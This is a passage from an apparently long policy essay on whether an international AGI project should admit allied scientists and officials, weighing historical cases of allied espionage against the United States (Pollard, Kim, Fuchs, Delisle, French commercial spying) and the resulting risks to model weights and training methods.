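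Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note, proposes spreading control more widely. The project's founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions but not the biggest ones. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

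This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but it would also stop an ally from taking a usable stored copy. It would not protect methods that scientists remember. Half the data centres would also be outside the United States, and the computers there would presumably need the weights in usable form to run the model. The note concedes that having more participants could make security harder.

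Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a looser arrangement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend each other and pool the intelligence that AI helps them collect. He does not propose putting allied officials inside American AI projects. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that a closed group would lack legitimacy with the countries it left out and could not verify what they were doing. Forethought acknowledges in its note that its own list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. An allied project would seem more legitimate than an American one to its members, but perhaps not to anyone else.

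Allies also supply intelligence, which could help an AGI project learn about hostile rivals and would-be thieves. British intelligence helped the United States foresee Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to The Cipher Brief. Allies can also withhold this help. Late in 2025, Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on drug boats in the Caribbean because they thought American strikes on the boats were illegal, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners* (2026).

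The United States can get many of these benefits without admitting allies, which weakens the case. A Dutch company can sell chip-making machines to Americans without seeing any of their code. In June 2026 the US government was keeping allies away from Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). That same month, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. Only skilled people and real oversight require admitting allied nationals. Still, an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't".

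### Judging allies one at a time

A more cautious version of the argument would admit only some allies. When Lewthwaite asked Colby about spying on allies, he replied, "Who are your allies?" Richelson gave Lewthwaite a way to tell them apart, saying that the likelihood of one ally running agents against another varies with the length and strength of the alliance. He thought the United States, for example, would be less likely to spy on the British than on the more independent French.

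A project that followed this approach would consider an ally's record of spying, how much it competes with the United States, and what kind of secret the ally would see. The kind of secret matters because friendly governments have wanted different things.

| Ally | What it sought in the public cases | What a project might guard most closely from it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Reports on its neighbours, American policy, some weapons technology | Plans for using the models in the Middle East |
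| South Korea | Reports on North Korea, American opinions of its own officials | Plans that affect Korea |
| France | Technology and trade positions that would help its companies | Training methods and model weights |
| Germany | Communications of the White House and other departments | Schedules and negotiating terms |

France looks like the worst partner for an AI project in this comparison, even though Pollard did more damage than any known French agent. Its intelligence service stole secrets for a computer company, and France now wants an independent AI industry. South Korea looks better, since nobody has shown that it set out to recruit Kim, and it has chip factories to offer. Britain, Canada and Australia look best, and they barely appear in the record.

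An obvious difficulty with this approach is that what an ally sought in the past may not predict what it would want from AGI. A very capable AI model could help its owner analyse intelligence, design weapons and run companies, so Israel, South Korea and France might all want the same model weights. Sorting by the kind of secret works better for plans and schedules than for weights and methods. The tests can also conflict, as in Germany's case. Germany eavesdropped on the White House for years, but the United States also eavesdropped on Germany's chancellor, and Forethought would make Germany a founder because of its place in the chip supply chain.

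The US government already treats some allies differently from others, though not mainly because of their spying. Axios described the Trump administration as asking how each partner can help the United States win the AI race. In October 2026 the administration dropped a request that American developers not show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. This is a good example of selective admission, because one trusted ally gets early access for a stated purpose. The risk is that British officials will learn what American models can do before almost anyone else, but they can test the models without learning how to build one.

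CSIS's *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* makes a similar argument about ordinary intelligence. It recommends relaxing some security rules for allies, helping them improve their own procedures, and sharing more low-risk information. The last recommendation would not cover the weights of an AGI model, which are not low-risk.

### Whether an AGI leak would cost too much

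Supporters of exclusion reply that the United States could forgive Pollard's handlers because it survived the loss of the secrets they took. It might not survive the loss of an AGI model, in which case its long history of forgiving allies would be irrelevant.

Those who would admit allies can answer that excluding them might also end in disaster. If AGI matters enough to make a leak intolerable, losing the race to a hostile state would be intolerable too, and allied help might prevent it. Suppose admitting allies raises the chance of a serious leak by p and lowers the chance that a hostile state gets AGI first by q. If a leak would do harm L and a hostile state getting AGI first would do harm R, admission is worth the risk when q × R is greater than p × L.

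Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 4 percentage points and that a hostile state's victory would be four times as bad as a leak to an ally. Admitting the ally is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that victory by more than 1 point. If the leak would be as bad as the victory itself, because the secret would soon reach the hostile state anyway, admission has to lower the chance by more than 4 points. Making AGI more important raises both L and R, so it does not by itself favour admitting or excluding allies.

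The calculation shows that advocates of admission need to prove that the reduction q comes from letting allied people in, rather than from allied chips and money that the United States could have obtained without admitting anyone. The case is easy to make for a few exceptional scientists, but for a large contingent of officials and engineers it depends on whether allies would refuse to help unless their people were admitted.

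Allies excluded from an American AGI project might resist. Forethought lists threats they could make, such as withholding chip-making machines or barring their citizens from American projects, but admits that many seem unlikely today. Belfield thinks allies could try to build a rival project, but doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American protection against China to join it. Britain, at least, has a reason to want more than a promise of future benefits, because it gave research and scientists to the atomic bomb project and the United States denied it access to the bomb after the war.

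## Would sharing or punishment stop an ally from spying?

If allies spy because the United States withholds secrets they need, agreed access to an AGI project would remove part of their reason to steal from it. If they spy because they face little punishment when Washington catches them, access alone would not stop them, and the United States would have to punish spying more severely. The known cases give some support to both explanations, but the two remedies can work against each other.

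### What edited reports leave out

The United States rarely gives an ally an original intelligence report. Weinberger told Pollard's judge that senior officials weigh the drawbacks of each release against what they expect in return. They usually redact the document first to protect the source and the more sensitive content. Only a few partners, whose interests are permanently tied to America's, get almost everything.

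An ally that receives edited reports learns that fuller versions exist. The missing passages might contain the detail it most needs, such as the exact position of a radar. They might also show whether the Americans cut them to protect a source or to stop the ally from acting. An ally that received nothing would know less about what to look for, so a little sharing could increase the motive to spy, though more sharing could then reduce it.

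Something like this happened with the NSA signals manual that Israel wanted from Pollard. According to the CIA assessment, Yagur showed Pollard the manual's first chapter when asking him for the rest. How Israel got that chapter is not public. Yagur also asked for other documents by name, so he already knew they existed.

Pollard gave Israel original documents. In a passage released in 2014, Weinberger complained that these "had not been 'sanitized'", which made the harm much worse. Klein (2015), in *Exposed*, an article sympathetic to Pollard, took this to mean that Israel was not supposed to receive full intelligence on some subjects. That is probably right, but Weinberger also had to worry about sources, since an unedited report on Syria can reveal how the Americans were watching Syria.

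### How far the complaints explain the spying

Israel's complaints had some basis. American officials acknowledged refusing to give Israel certain information on troop deployments in Jordan and Egypt, according to a New York Times report published the week after Pollard's arrest (Pear, 1985, *Experts Say U.S. and Israel Have a History of Cooperation on Intelligence*). Israelis also complained of delays, which they said had forced them to fly extra reconnaissance missions over Arab countries. They wanted American satellites to send pictures directly to ground stations in Israel, but Washington had not agreed.

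Yagur's requests fit this account. Among other documents, he wanted an Egyptian study of Israel's air force and a Westinghouse study of Egypt's air defences, but Pollard could find neither. Egypt and Jordan were also friends of the United States. They would have had good reason to stop confiding in American officials who passed details of their deployments to Israel, so Washington could not have shared this information without betraying another partner.

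Washington's withholding of intelligence explains the agents' behaviour better than their handlers'. Pollard and Kim both said they were giving a friend intelligence that Washington should have shared. *Spying on Friends and Foes* (Dictus, 2022) describes a third American, Thomas Dolce, who admitted in 1988 to supplying South Africa with documents on the Soviet military and reportedly gave the FBI much the same reason. Sharing more might therefore reduce the number of volunteers. But spies have good reason to claim a respectable motive, and the CIA assessors thought Pollard was considering espionage before the 1982 conference that he blamed for it.

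Some spies also passed on American assessments of the ally itself, which no sharing agreement would cover. Pollard gave Israel an assessment of Israeli forces, and Kim passed on assessments of South Korean officials. According to Dictus, Lalas gave Greece an assessment of Greek intentions towards the former Yugoslavia.

### Spying alongside close cooperation

Sharing intelligence with Israel did not stop it from spying on the United States. Officials told Pear that cooperation had grown closer in the few years before 1985 and that Israel was receiving more satellite data. Pollard and Kadish were both delivering documents to Israel during this period. Harold Saunders, a former State Department official, told Engelberg he was surprised that the Israelis would need clandestine methods, given their contacts at every level of the American government.

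The two countries also had an understanding about spying. The CIA and Mossad reportedly agreed in 1951 not to spy on each other, but there is better evidence that they began cooperating that year than that they made this promise then. Tablet's *Spies Like Us* describes how David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, met the CIA's director in 1951 and persuaded him to try working with Israel. James Angleton, later the agency's counterintelligence chief, set up a formal liaison late that year, according to *The Israeli Account*. Pear, citing a book by Wolf Blitzer, dates the understanding to end covert operations to the Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953. If Blitzer was right, the two services may have worked together for a year or more before they promised to stop spying on each other.

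William Quandt, who served on the National Security Council staff under Nixon and Carter, told Pear that the United States ran no agents in Israel and had "a pretty clear understanding" that Israel ran none in America. Blitzer acknowledged violations by both sides. In 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to bug the Israeli and Egyptian cabins at the Camp David talks. Carter refused, but both delegations held their private conversations on the porches anyway.

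Even a sincere promise by Mossad might not have prevented the Pollard operation, because a separate agency, LAKAM, ran it. An understanding between two intelligence services works only to the extent that each government is willing to impose it on its other agencies.

The 2026 reports describe a similar mixture of cooperation and spying. The United States and Israel had just fought a war together, and senior officers from each country had been inside the other's command centres. Yet *US raises Israeli espionage threat level, citing concerns over intelligence gathering* (Edelson, 2026) reports that American officials suspected Israel of surveillance connected with the Iran talks. If they were right, Israel wanted to know what Trump might concede to Iran, which it would not have learned from more shared intelligence about Iran.

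### What presidents read about allies

Research on spying within alliances is scarce, and the most systematic study covers the American side. Dictus digitised the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that presidents receive each morning, for 1961 to 1973. He matched each item to the countries it concerned and scored their relations with the United States as 0 for communist countries, 1 for neutral, 2 for allied and 3 for NATO members. This produced 48,099 entries, including 12,576 on communist countries and 5,134 on NATO members. He then used software to count positive and negative words, treating "not good" as negative and "not bad" as positive, and ran a regression to test whether the counts rose with the score.

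Both counts rose slightly. The fitted equations give about 4.0 positive and 4.9 negative words for an entry on a communist country, and about 4.2 and 5.3 for one on a NATO ally. Both differences are less than half a word, in entries that averaged 70 words. Dictus also used four other dictionaries to measure positive and negative words as shares of the text, which accounts for the length of the entries, and both shares rose too.

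The items differed more clearly in subject than in tone. Those on communist countries were more often about missiles, borders and armed forces, while those on NATO members dealt more with party coalitions, the European economy and the dispute over Cyprus. Dictus concluded that an alliance changes what intelligence agencies report about a country. This contradicts the view he attributes to "realist" scholars that states treat friends and enemies alike as targets.

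The study cannot show whether sharing reduces spying. It measures what officials told American presidents about allies, much of which could have come from diplomats or newspapers. It doesn't measure what allies tried to learn about the United States. The regression's only explanatory variable is relations, so it doesn't account for how much intelligence Washington shared with each country. Counting words also doesn't identify whom they describe, so an item about a Soviet threat to Berlin would make the coverage of West Germany look negative. Israel had no formal alliance with the United States, so it would count as neutral under the study's rules.

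The study is more useful for the narrower point that presidents still received thousands of items about their NATO allies, "warts and all", despite having open access to them. Dictus notes that Americans could travel and do business freely in western Europe, and that NATO armed forces cooperated closely.

Dictus also reviewed Pentagon records of 180 people involved in spying on the United States between 1975 and 2008, and concluded that allies focus more on economic and political secrets than enemies do. The evidence for this is thin. Lalas passed some 700 documents, including American military plans for the Balkans, while Pollard and Kim passed mainly military intelligence. Dictus acknowledges that the records probably undercount spying by friendly governments.

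### Whether France could have been bought off

Sharing would have done least to stop French commercial spying. The US government did not own Texas Instruments' designs, and giving them to Bull would have hurt Texas Instruments as much as the theft did. Boeing's bidding strategy was useful to Airbus only because the two companies were competing.

Legal sales might have met part of the demand for American technology. Ronald Hoffman, a manager at an American defence contractor, sold four Japanese companies software that identified rockets from their exhaust trails, which he had helped develop under a classified Air Force contract. He made $750,000 from his side business before his arrest in 1990. Dictus treats this as spying by Japan, though he shows only that companies bought the software. Since they were willing to pay, they might have bought it lawfully if Washington had permitted the export.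 French companies could also have licensed some American technology, but stealing it was cheaper, and no firm would sell a rival its plans for the next contract.

Washington could offer to limit its spying on France if France did the same, as the two intelligence services reportedly agreed in 1990. The arrangement depended on each side believing that the other would notice a breach and respond.

### Who paid when Washington caught an ally

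Eitan assured Pollard that Washington would take no drastic action, and he may have had reason to. In December 1985 The New York Times reported that the FBI knew of at least a dozen incidents in which American officials had given classified information to Israelis. According to a motion in Pollard's case, the Justice Department had prosecuted none of them.

Agents have paid much more than the governments they served.

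| | Israel, after Pollard | South Korea, after Kim | France, after its commercial spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Life sentence, 30 years served | Nine-year sentence, about seven served | Recruits lost their jobs |
| Foreign officers | Sella indicted but never tried; others left the country | Baek recalled | Two officials reportedly recalled in 1993 |
| Promises | Disbanded LAKAM, apologised and promised to stop | None made public | Reportedly agreed in 1990 to stop |
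| Lasting loss of access | None made public | None made public | None made public |
| Later allegations | Bugging and phone surveillance | Cultivation of Sue Mi Terry | Attempts to get stealth and Osprey technology |

Washington may have imposed penalties it never announced. The clearest formal restriction on friendly countries is the Energy Department's list of sensitive countries. The department added South Korea 29 years after Kim's arrest, so the listing was hardly a punishment for his spying.

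An agent's prison sentence can still harm the government he spied for. Israeli leaders used up favours trying to help Pollard for decades. When Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin asked for clemency in 1993, the US defense secretary, Les Aspin, opposed it, citing among other things the need to control which intelligence reaches foreign governments, according to Richelson. Israel also faced severe criticism from American Jewish leaders, whose support it valued. But polls and press commentary suggested that many Israelis thought their government should have helped Pollard once he was caught. If a government expects its public to be angrier about abandoning a spy than about recruiting one, it has little domestic reason to stop spying.

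Long prison sentences may also deter people from volunteering to spy. Pollard's life sentence did not deter Kim, who offered his services about nine years later, but nobody can know how many other people it did deter.

Washington has good reasons to go easy on allied governments. If it cuts off an ally, it loses what that ally supplies in return. Theft can also weaken the threat of a cut-off. In The Jerusalem Post's *Three decades of US lies about Jonathan Pollard unmasked*, Pollard's lawyers quoted prosecutors as saying that his deliveries had undermined American "bargaining leverage" in future exchanges with Israel. And if Washington punished an ally by withholding intelligence, the ally would have a new reason to steal it.

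The evidence on whether penalties changed behaviour is mixed. Nobody has publicly shown that Israel paid another American official to carry out documents after Pollard, and the later allegations mostly concern listening devices and phone software. The scandal may have led Israel to avoid American agents, or electronic spying may have become easier. If American officials were right, France broke its 1990 promise within about a year. Punishment also had only a limited effect on the United States. After France expelled five Americans in 1995, the CIA suspended almost all its work there, but American spying on other allies continued, including on Angela Merkel.

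### If allies had access to part of an AGI project

Suppose the United States let allied scientists test an AGI project's models for dangerous abilities but withheld the training methods and model weights. If withholding drives spying, allied governments would concentrate on what was withheld, which their own scientists could identify for them. Spying attempts should also become less frequent each time the project gave its partners more access. Project officials could check whether they detected fewer attempts, though a drop might also mean that the partners had become better at hiding them.

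Two kinds of spying would probably continue even if allies had very wide access. Allied governments would still want to know how Washington planned to use the models in disputes that affected them. And American developers' competitors in allied countries would still want the developers' methods, whatever their governments were allowed to see.

If the mild consequences of being caught matter more than how much the United States shares, an ally would try to steal the weights and methods even under a generous agreement, as long as it expected Washington to overlook the attempt. The number of attempts should then depend on how the agreement punished governments. It could, for example, suspend all of a country's staff if any of its agencies spied on the project. This would cover cases like Israel's, where Mossad promised not to spy on the United States but another agency, LAKAM, did. A long prison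 sentence for the scientist involved would matter less to his government.

Sharing would also let Washington threaten to suspend an ally that relied on the project for each new model. This threat would work only while the ally still needed the project. It might deter an ally from stealing plans or a single training method, but it would be a much weaker deterrent to stealing weights that the ally could run on its own computers.

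## Would a secret stop with the ally?

An AGI secret that an ally obtains, by theft or by agreement, may spread further. The day before Pollard's sentencing in 1987, the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia filed the *Government's Reply to Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum*, which included a warning that Israel might give American secrets to hostile countries or lose secrets to them.

A secret can reach a hostile state through an ally in three ways. The ally may sell or trade it. A hostile state's agent inside the ally's government may steal it. Or a scientist whom the ally sends to an American project may already be working for the hostile state.

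Pollard's lawyers argued that there was no real danger of Israel letting others see the material, because Israel wanted it for its own survival and would lose that advantage by sharing it. They added that any weakness in Israel's security would also expose the documents the United States chose to share. The U.S. Attorney replied that the United States accepted the risk of a leak for those less sensitive documents, but not for the more highly classified ones that Pollard took.

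The lawyers' second point is a good one, and it complicates the case for sharing more with allies to prevent spying. Agreed access may remove an ally's reason to steal, but a Russian or Chinese agent in the ally's capital can copy a secret just as easily whether the United States shared it or the ally stole it.

### Israeli sales to China

The best-known allegations that an ally resold American technology concern Israel and China. Clarke (1998), in *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States*, wrote that American intelligence agencies believed Israel sold or traded what it collected, especially to China, for profit, political ties, and access to other sources of arms and intelligence. Clarke, a foreign-policy scholar, is a severe critic of Israel, and he reports this charge without identifying a specific transaction.

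An ally's transfer to a third country can be illegal even if no spying was involved, because the Arms Export Control Act forbids a country that receives American weapons or designs from passing them on without permission.

| Technology | Allegation | Investigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air-defence missile | Israel gave its secrets to China | American team visited Israel in 1992 | No evidence found |
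| Various American items | Israel had passed them on since about 1983 | State Department inspector general's audit, 1992 | A "systematic and growing pattern" of unauthorised transfers |
| Lavi fighter | Its design helped China build the J-10 | No published inquiry | Disputed |
| Phalcon airborne radar | Its sale would help China against Taiwan | American objections, no charge of theft | Israel cancelled the sale in 2000 |
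| Harpy attack drone | Israel was upgrading drones it had sold to China | American inquiries, 2004 and 2005 | Israel tightened its export controls |
| Miniature cooler used in missiles | It reached China | American inquiry, reported in 2013 | An Israeli export official resigned |

The Patriot inquiry and the inspector general's audit became public in the same week of 1992. Their findings are compatible because the team that went to Israel was looking for one missile's technology, while the auditors covered many kinds of equipment. The auditors relied on intelligence reports they could not publish. The public version of their report did not name the country, but officials told reporters it was Israel. Israel denied the charge.

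The United States largely paid for the Lavi, a fighter jet that Israel developed and then abandoned in 1987. US naval intelligence later reported that American technology had reached China through the project. China's J-10 fighter resembles the Lavi, but several European fighters have the same general layout. Israel has acknowledged selling China some aircraft technology but denies that any of it was American.

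A dispute like this is hard to settle once an ally's engineers have absorbed a foreign technique into their own work. Clarke describes a 1986 case in which guards at Recon/Optical, an Illinois maker of aerial surveillance equipment, caught three Israeli air force officers taking 50,000 pages of technical documents. The officers had a contractual right to visit the plant, which makes them close to allied insiders. They had been passing papers to an Israeli competitor for at least a year. Arbitrators called the conduct "perfidious" and ordered Israel to pay $3 million. The stolen optics apparently went into an Israeli reconnaissance satellite. If Israel had then sold a similar camera abroad, an American inspector would have had trouble telling whose ideas were in it.

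The Phalcon and the Harpy were Israeli products, and Israel said they contained no American technology. Washington objected because they would make China more dangerous to Taiwan and to American forces. The two cases are therefore poor evidence that Israel sells American secrets, but they do suggest that a close partner may see the United States' main rival as a good customer. They also show that Washington can stop a sale it knows about. Israel had to compensate China for the Phalcon, and during the Harpy dispute the Pentagon froze cooperation on the F-35 fighter.

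According to Pollard's lawyers, Rafael Eitan asked him for documents on Israel's arms dealings with other countries, particularly China, and Pollard refused. Israel evidently wanted to find out how much Washington knew about those dealings. The lawyers also said that the United States had sometimes welcomed onward transfer, as when Israel supplied American arms to Taiwan, with Washington's encouragement, after the United States recognised the government in Beijing.

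The cases make it likely that Israel at times passed on American technology without permission, but none is a proven sale to China of secrets Israel had stolen. An ally would also have less reason to sell an AGI model than a radar. A country can sell a radar and keep to itself the ability to make more, whereas selling the weights of its best model would give the buyer a complete copy. It would do better to sell access to the model, or weapons the model had helped design.

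### Whether Pollard's documents reached Moscow

A month after Pollard's sentencing, the Los Angeles Times' *Pollard's Stiff Sentence Laid to Scope of Spying* (1987) reported, citing intelligence sources, that some of his material might have been "brokered away" to other countries or stolen by foreign spies, including the KGB, the Soviet security service. The journalist Seymour Hersh popularized a stronger version of the claim, which first appeared in his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, according to a hostile *Media Monitor* column in The Jewish Press (Maoz, 1999).

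The fullest account is in *Why Pollard Should Never Be Released (The Traitor)*, a New Yorker article (Hersh, 1999). American officials told Hersh that Israel had repackaged Pollard's material and traded it to Moscow for the emigration of Soviet Jews, perhaps including scientists who had worked on missiles and nuclear weapons. Most of the officials were anonymous. They said they were talking because they no longer trusted President Clinton to keep Pollard in prison, so they had a reason to overstate the damage.

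Hersh's most dramatic evidence is a remark by William Casey, the CIA director. A retired CIA station chief recalled Casey telling him in December 1985 that Israel had used Pollard to get the complete American plan of attack on the Soviet Union, and had traded it to the Soviets for emigrants. Casey had died by the time Hersh wrote. Duane Clarridge, who ran the agency's secret operations in Europe, remembered Casey hinting that the material had gone beyond Israel, but Casey never told him how he knew. Robert Gates, who became Casey's deputy in 1986, said Casey had never mentioned any specific information about it. The only theory Gates had heard was that the KGB had stolen the documents from Israel.

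The date of Casey's remark, December 1985, is another problem. According to the U.S. Attorney, Pollard did not reveal which documents he had passed until after his guilty plea in June 1986. Casey could have known of papers seized at the arrest, or had a source of his own, but nobody yet had a reliable list. A plan for nuclear war also does not appear among the subjects of the documents that investigators later identified. It would be surprising if a naval analyst who covered terrorism in the Caribbean had access to one.

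Hersh's officials also pointed to documents describing how the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines, information they said was of practical use only to Moscow. But Pollard chose most of the material himself and took it in bulk, so his taking a document does not show that Israel wanted it, let alone had a buyer for it.

The theory that the KGB stole the documents is more plausible, because Soviet intelligence had certainly penetrated Israel. In 1987 Israel arrested Shabtai Kalmanovitch, an immigrant businessman who spied for Moscow. It later convicted Shimon Levinson, who had been in charge of security at the prime minister's office in the mid-1980s. A retired American admiral told Hersh there was "no question" that the Russians had got a lot of Pollard's material. But an official who had worked on the case said investigators could not show that Pollard's documents had reached Moscow, so they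 suggested the possibility in Weinberger's declaration to the court.

The CIA damage assessment does not settle whether the material went beyond Israel. Its summary lists "the possibility of extended compromise" of some of the material to third countries among the risks of the case, but censors have blacked out the text under a later heading on the subject. The hidden passage could contain evidence, or only reasoning about Soviet agents in Israel. The word "possibility" suggests that the assessors had no proof in October 1987, nearly two years after the arrest.

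The most serious rumour about Pollard was that his spying had got people killed. Aish's *The Truth About Jonathan Pollard*, an article defending him, recounts the story that he had given Israel a list of every American spy in the Soviet Union and that a Soviet agent inside Mossad had passed it to Moscow. The CIA did lose most of its Soviet agents in 1985 and 1986, and it still did not know why when Pollard was sentenced. The main cause was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in the spring of 1985. Robert Hanssen of the FBI betrayed some of the same people that autumn. The FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994 or Hanssen until 2001.

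Their guilt removes the main reason for blaming Pollard for the deaths, though it doesn't clear him of every possible loss. Prosecutors had said that a competent analyst could identify some human sources from the reports he sold. The NSA's signals manual would also have been valuable to Moscow. A Soviet officer who read it could have moved the signals the Americans were intercepting, or left them in place and used them to send false information, which the Americans might never have noticed.

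Prosecutors also raised the possibility that Pollard had been the victim of a "false flag", in which a hostile service poses as a friendly one. MERIP (1990), in a review of a book on the case, noted that KGB officers had pretended to be Israelis before, and that one member of John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy believed he was helping Israel. Pollard's lawyers answered that he had met Sella, a well-known war hero, and had questioned his handlers at length. Israel later admitted that Pollard was its agent, which ruled out a false flag in his case. But a researcher who would never knowingly help China might still give a training method to a Chinese agent posing as a British or Israeli official.

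### A Canadian officer and an American network

In July 2007 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer whose marriage was collapsing, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell secrets. For more than four years he passed secrets about once a month to Russian military intelligence, which paid him roughly $3,000 each time.

Delisle worked at an intelligence centre in Halifax, where he had access to Stone Ghost, a network the United States and its Five Eyes partners use to share defence intelligence. He searched it for reports that mentioned Russia, copied them onto a floppy disk, and moved them to a memory stick on an ordinary computer. At home he pasted the text into a draft email in an account his handlers could also open, so neither side had to send a message. He told police that little of the material was Canadian and much of it belonged to the allies. Police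 arrested him in January 2012, and a Canadian court later sentenced him to 20 years.

Canada received the intelligence lawfully, used it as agreed and prosecuted Delisle for selling it. He never joined an American programme, so even careful vetting of foreigners at American sites could not have stopped him. An American AGI project that admitted no Canadians could still face the same danger if it sent its reports or its model to a computer in Halifax.

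Allies run this risk with the United States too. Edward Snowden took British secrets along with American ones.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933, after Hitler came to power. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited him for Britain's secret work on an atomic bomb. Fuchs soon offered to help Soviet intelligence. He became a British citizen in 1942 and sailed to America with the British mission at the end of 1943.

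He first worked in New York on separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. There he began meeting Harry Gold, an American chemist who served as a Soviet courier. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. He worked in its theoretical division on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. In 1945 he gave Gold a description of the bomb, including its main dimensions. He returned to Britain in 1946, took a senior post in its nuclear programme, and kept spying until 1949.

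Britain told American security officers that it had cleared its scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted this, and the Americans did not investigate Fuchs themselves. MI5, the British security service, had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but gave it little weight, partly because it came from a German consul serving the Nazi government. Groves later complained that the British had never investigated Fuchs properly.

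Codebreakers identified him from wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950 and received 14 years in prison, the maximum for the offence. By then the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

The Fuchs case is the closest to that of an allied scientist in an AGI project. The United States built the atomic bomb in a secret crash programme that it believed it had to finish before an enemy did. Fuchs joined under an agreement between governments, and his own government vouched for him. He worked on the central problem and understood it well enough to explain it. Hans Bethe, the head of his division, considered him one of its most valuable members. An AGI project that admits allied scientists for their talent would give its greatest access to people like him.

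Fuchs gave British secrets to the Soviet Union before he had any American ones, so his case is not an example of an ally spying on the United States. A project could trust the British government completely and still admit a spy like him.

Another Briton, the diplomat Donald Maclean, had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s. After the war, while posted to the British embassy in Washington, he was one of the secretaries of the committee through which the United States, Britain and Canada managed their atomic cooperation. He was not a physicist, but he could tell Moscow about the allies' uranium supplies and their disagreements.

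Americans at Los Alamos spied for Moscow as well. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist who volunteered to spy in 1944, also passed on the principle of implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied rough sketches of the moulds for the explosives. Decades later, historians identified a fourth spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer. Like Fuchs, all three Americans acted mainly out of sympathy for communism. American security officers missed them even though no foreign government had vouched for them.

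The British mission at Los Alamos had about two dozen members, one of them a known spy, while the laboratory employed thousands of people and had three known spies among the Americans. This is weak evidence that the British were more dangerous, because a rate based on one man means little and most of the Americans knew too little about the bomb's design to be worth recruiting. Still, keeping the British out would have deprived Moscow of its best source at Los Alamos and left it with Hall. Soviet scientists would also have lost the chance to check the two men's accounts of implosion against each other, which was valuable to a government that suspected it was being fed false information.

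The United States would also have lost the work of Fuchs and the rest of the mission. Fuchs's exposure hurt Britain as well, because in 1950 it helped end talks on restoring the nuclear cooperation that Congress had cut off after the war.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

For model weights, the most serious danger is that a hostile state will steal a copy from an ally. The thief does not need to understand the model, just as Delisle did not need to understand the sources behind the reports he copied. Each additional holder of the weights gives the thief another target. To use invented figures, if a hostile service had an independent 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each holder, its yearly chance of stealing them from at least one of five holders would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The real figure would depend most on the weakest holder, because a sensible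 thief would concentrate there.

An ally that stole the weights might protect them less well than one that received them by agreement. Either ally would want to keep such an advantage for itself, so Weinberger's view that a friendly state has no incentive to guard American secrets is too pessimistic for weights. But an ally that stole them would have to hide the theft, so it could not ask American experts to help secure its copy, or warn Washington if that copy leaked. A project can avoid much of this danger by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting allies send questions to the model.

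For algorithmic secrets, an allied scientist who already works for a hostile state is a greater threat than someone who can only steal documents. Someone like Delisle could steal a written account of a training method, but a scientist like Fuchs could also explain why it works, answer questions about it and say which approaches had failed. Even a sincere promise from his government would not stop him, because the government would not know he was working for a hostile state.

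An ally's own trade endangers methods more than weights. A company in an allied country could build an American technique into its own products, then license them or set up a joint venture in China. This could happen without its government ever deciding to betray anyone. Investigators would face the same difficulty as with the Lavi, since the company could say its engineers had thought of the idea themselves.

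## Would an insider be caught in time?

Jonathan Pollard spied for 17 months before investigators stopped him. Some others who passed secrets abroad did so for much longer. An insider could steal a copy of an AGI project's model weights in one evening, so catching the thief a year later might do little good.

### How long the spies lasted

The table runs roughly from the quickest discovery to the slowest. It leaves out spies who were never caught, so the typical spy may last longer than these people did.

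| Person | Time before discovery | What gave them away |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Goldberg | Hours | His employer was logging every computer command |
| Nathan Laatsch (alleged) | Under three months from offer to arrest | A tip to the FBI |
| Robert Kim | Probably under four months; arrest after about nine | His contact with a foreign attaché |
| Ali Alzabarah | About six months | An FBI inquiry |
| Jonathan Toebbe | Over eight months before the FBI had his offer | Brazil passed it on |
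| Jonathan Pollard | 17 months | A co-worker's report |
| Michael Schwartz | 22 months | Not public |
| Klaus Fuchs | About eight years | Decoded Soviet telegrams |
| Steven Lalas | 16 years | A Greek diplomat's slip |
| Ben-Ami Kadish | Charged 29 years after he began | Not public |

Routine security checks caught none of the people whose discovery is public. Goldberg's boss started logging his activity because Goldberg had suddenly begun working late. Navy investigators watched Kim, and later intercepted his mail, because they had learned of his contact with Captain Baek. The Americans found Fuchs and Lalas only by learning what another government knew.

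Pollard was also caught partly by luck. The exposure of John Walker's Soviet spy ring in May 1985 had made naval intelligence more alert, and that autumn the officer in charge of Pollard's centre began quietly watching him. By the time a co-worker saw him taking papers out, he had been making large deliveries every two weeks for nine months. The CIA assessors thought his supervisor and colleagues should have become suspicious much sooner. Flexible working hours made his odd schedule look normal, and his courier card gave him an excuse for carrying papers.

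Israel's friendship with the United States made detection even harder. Israel was not on the Attorney General's list of "criteria countries", so American counterintelligence was not watching it especially closely. The assessors wanted this corrected.

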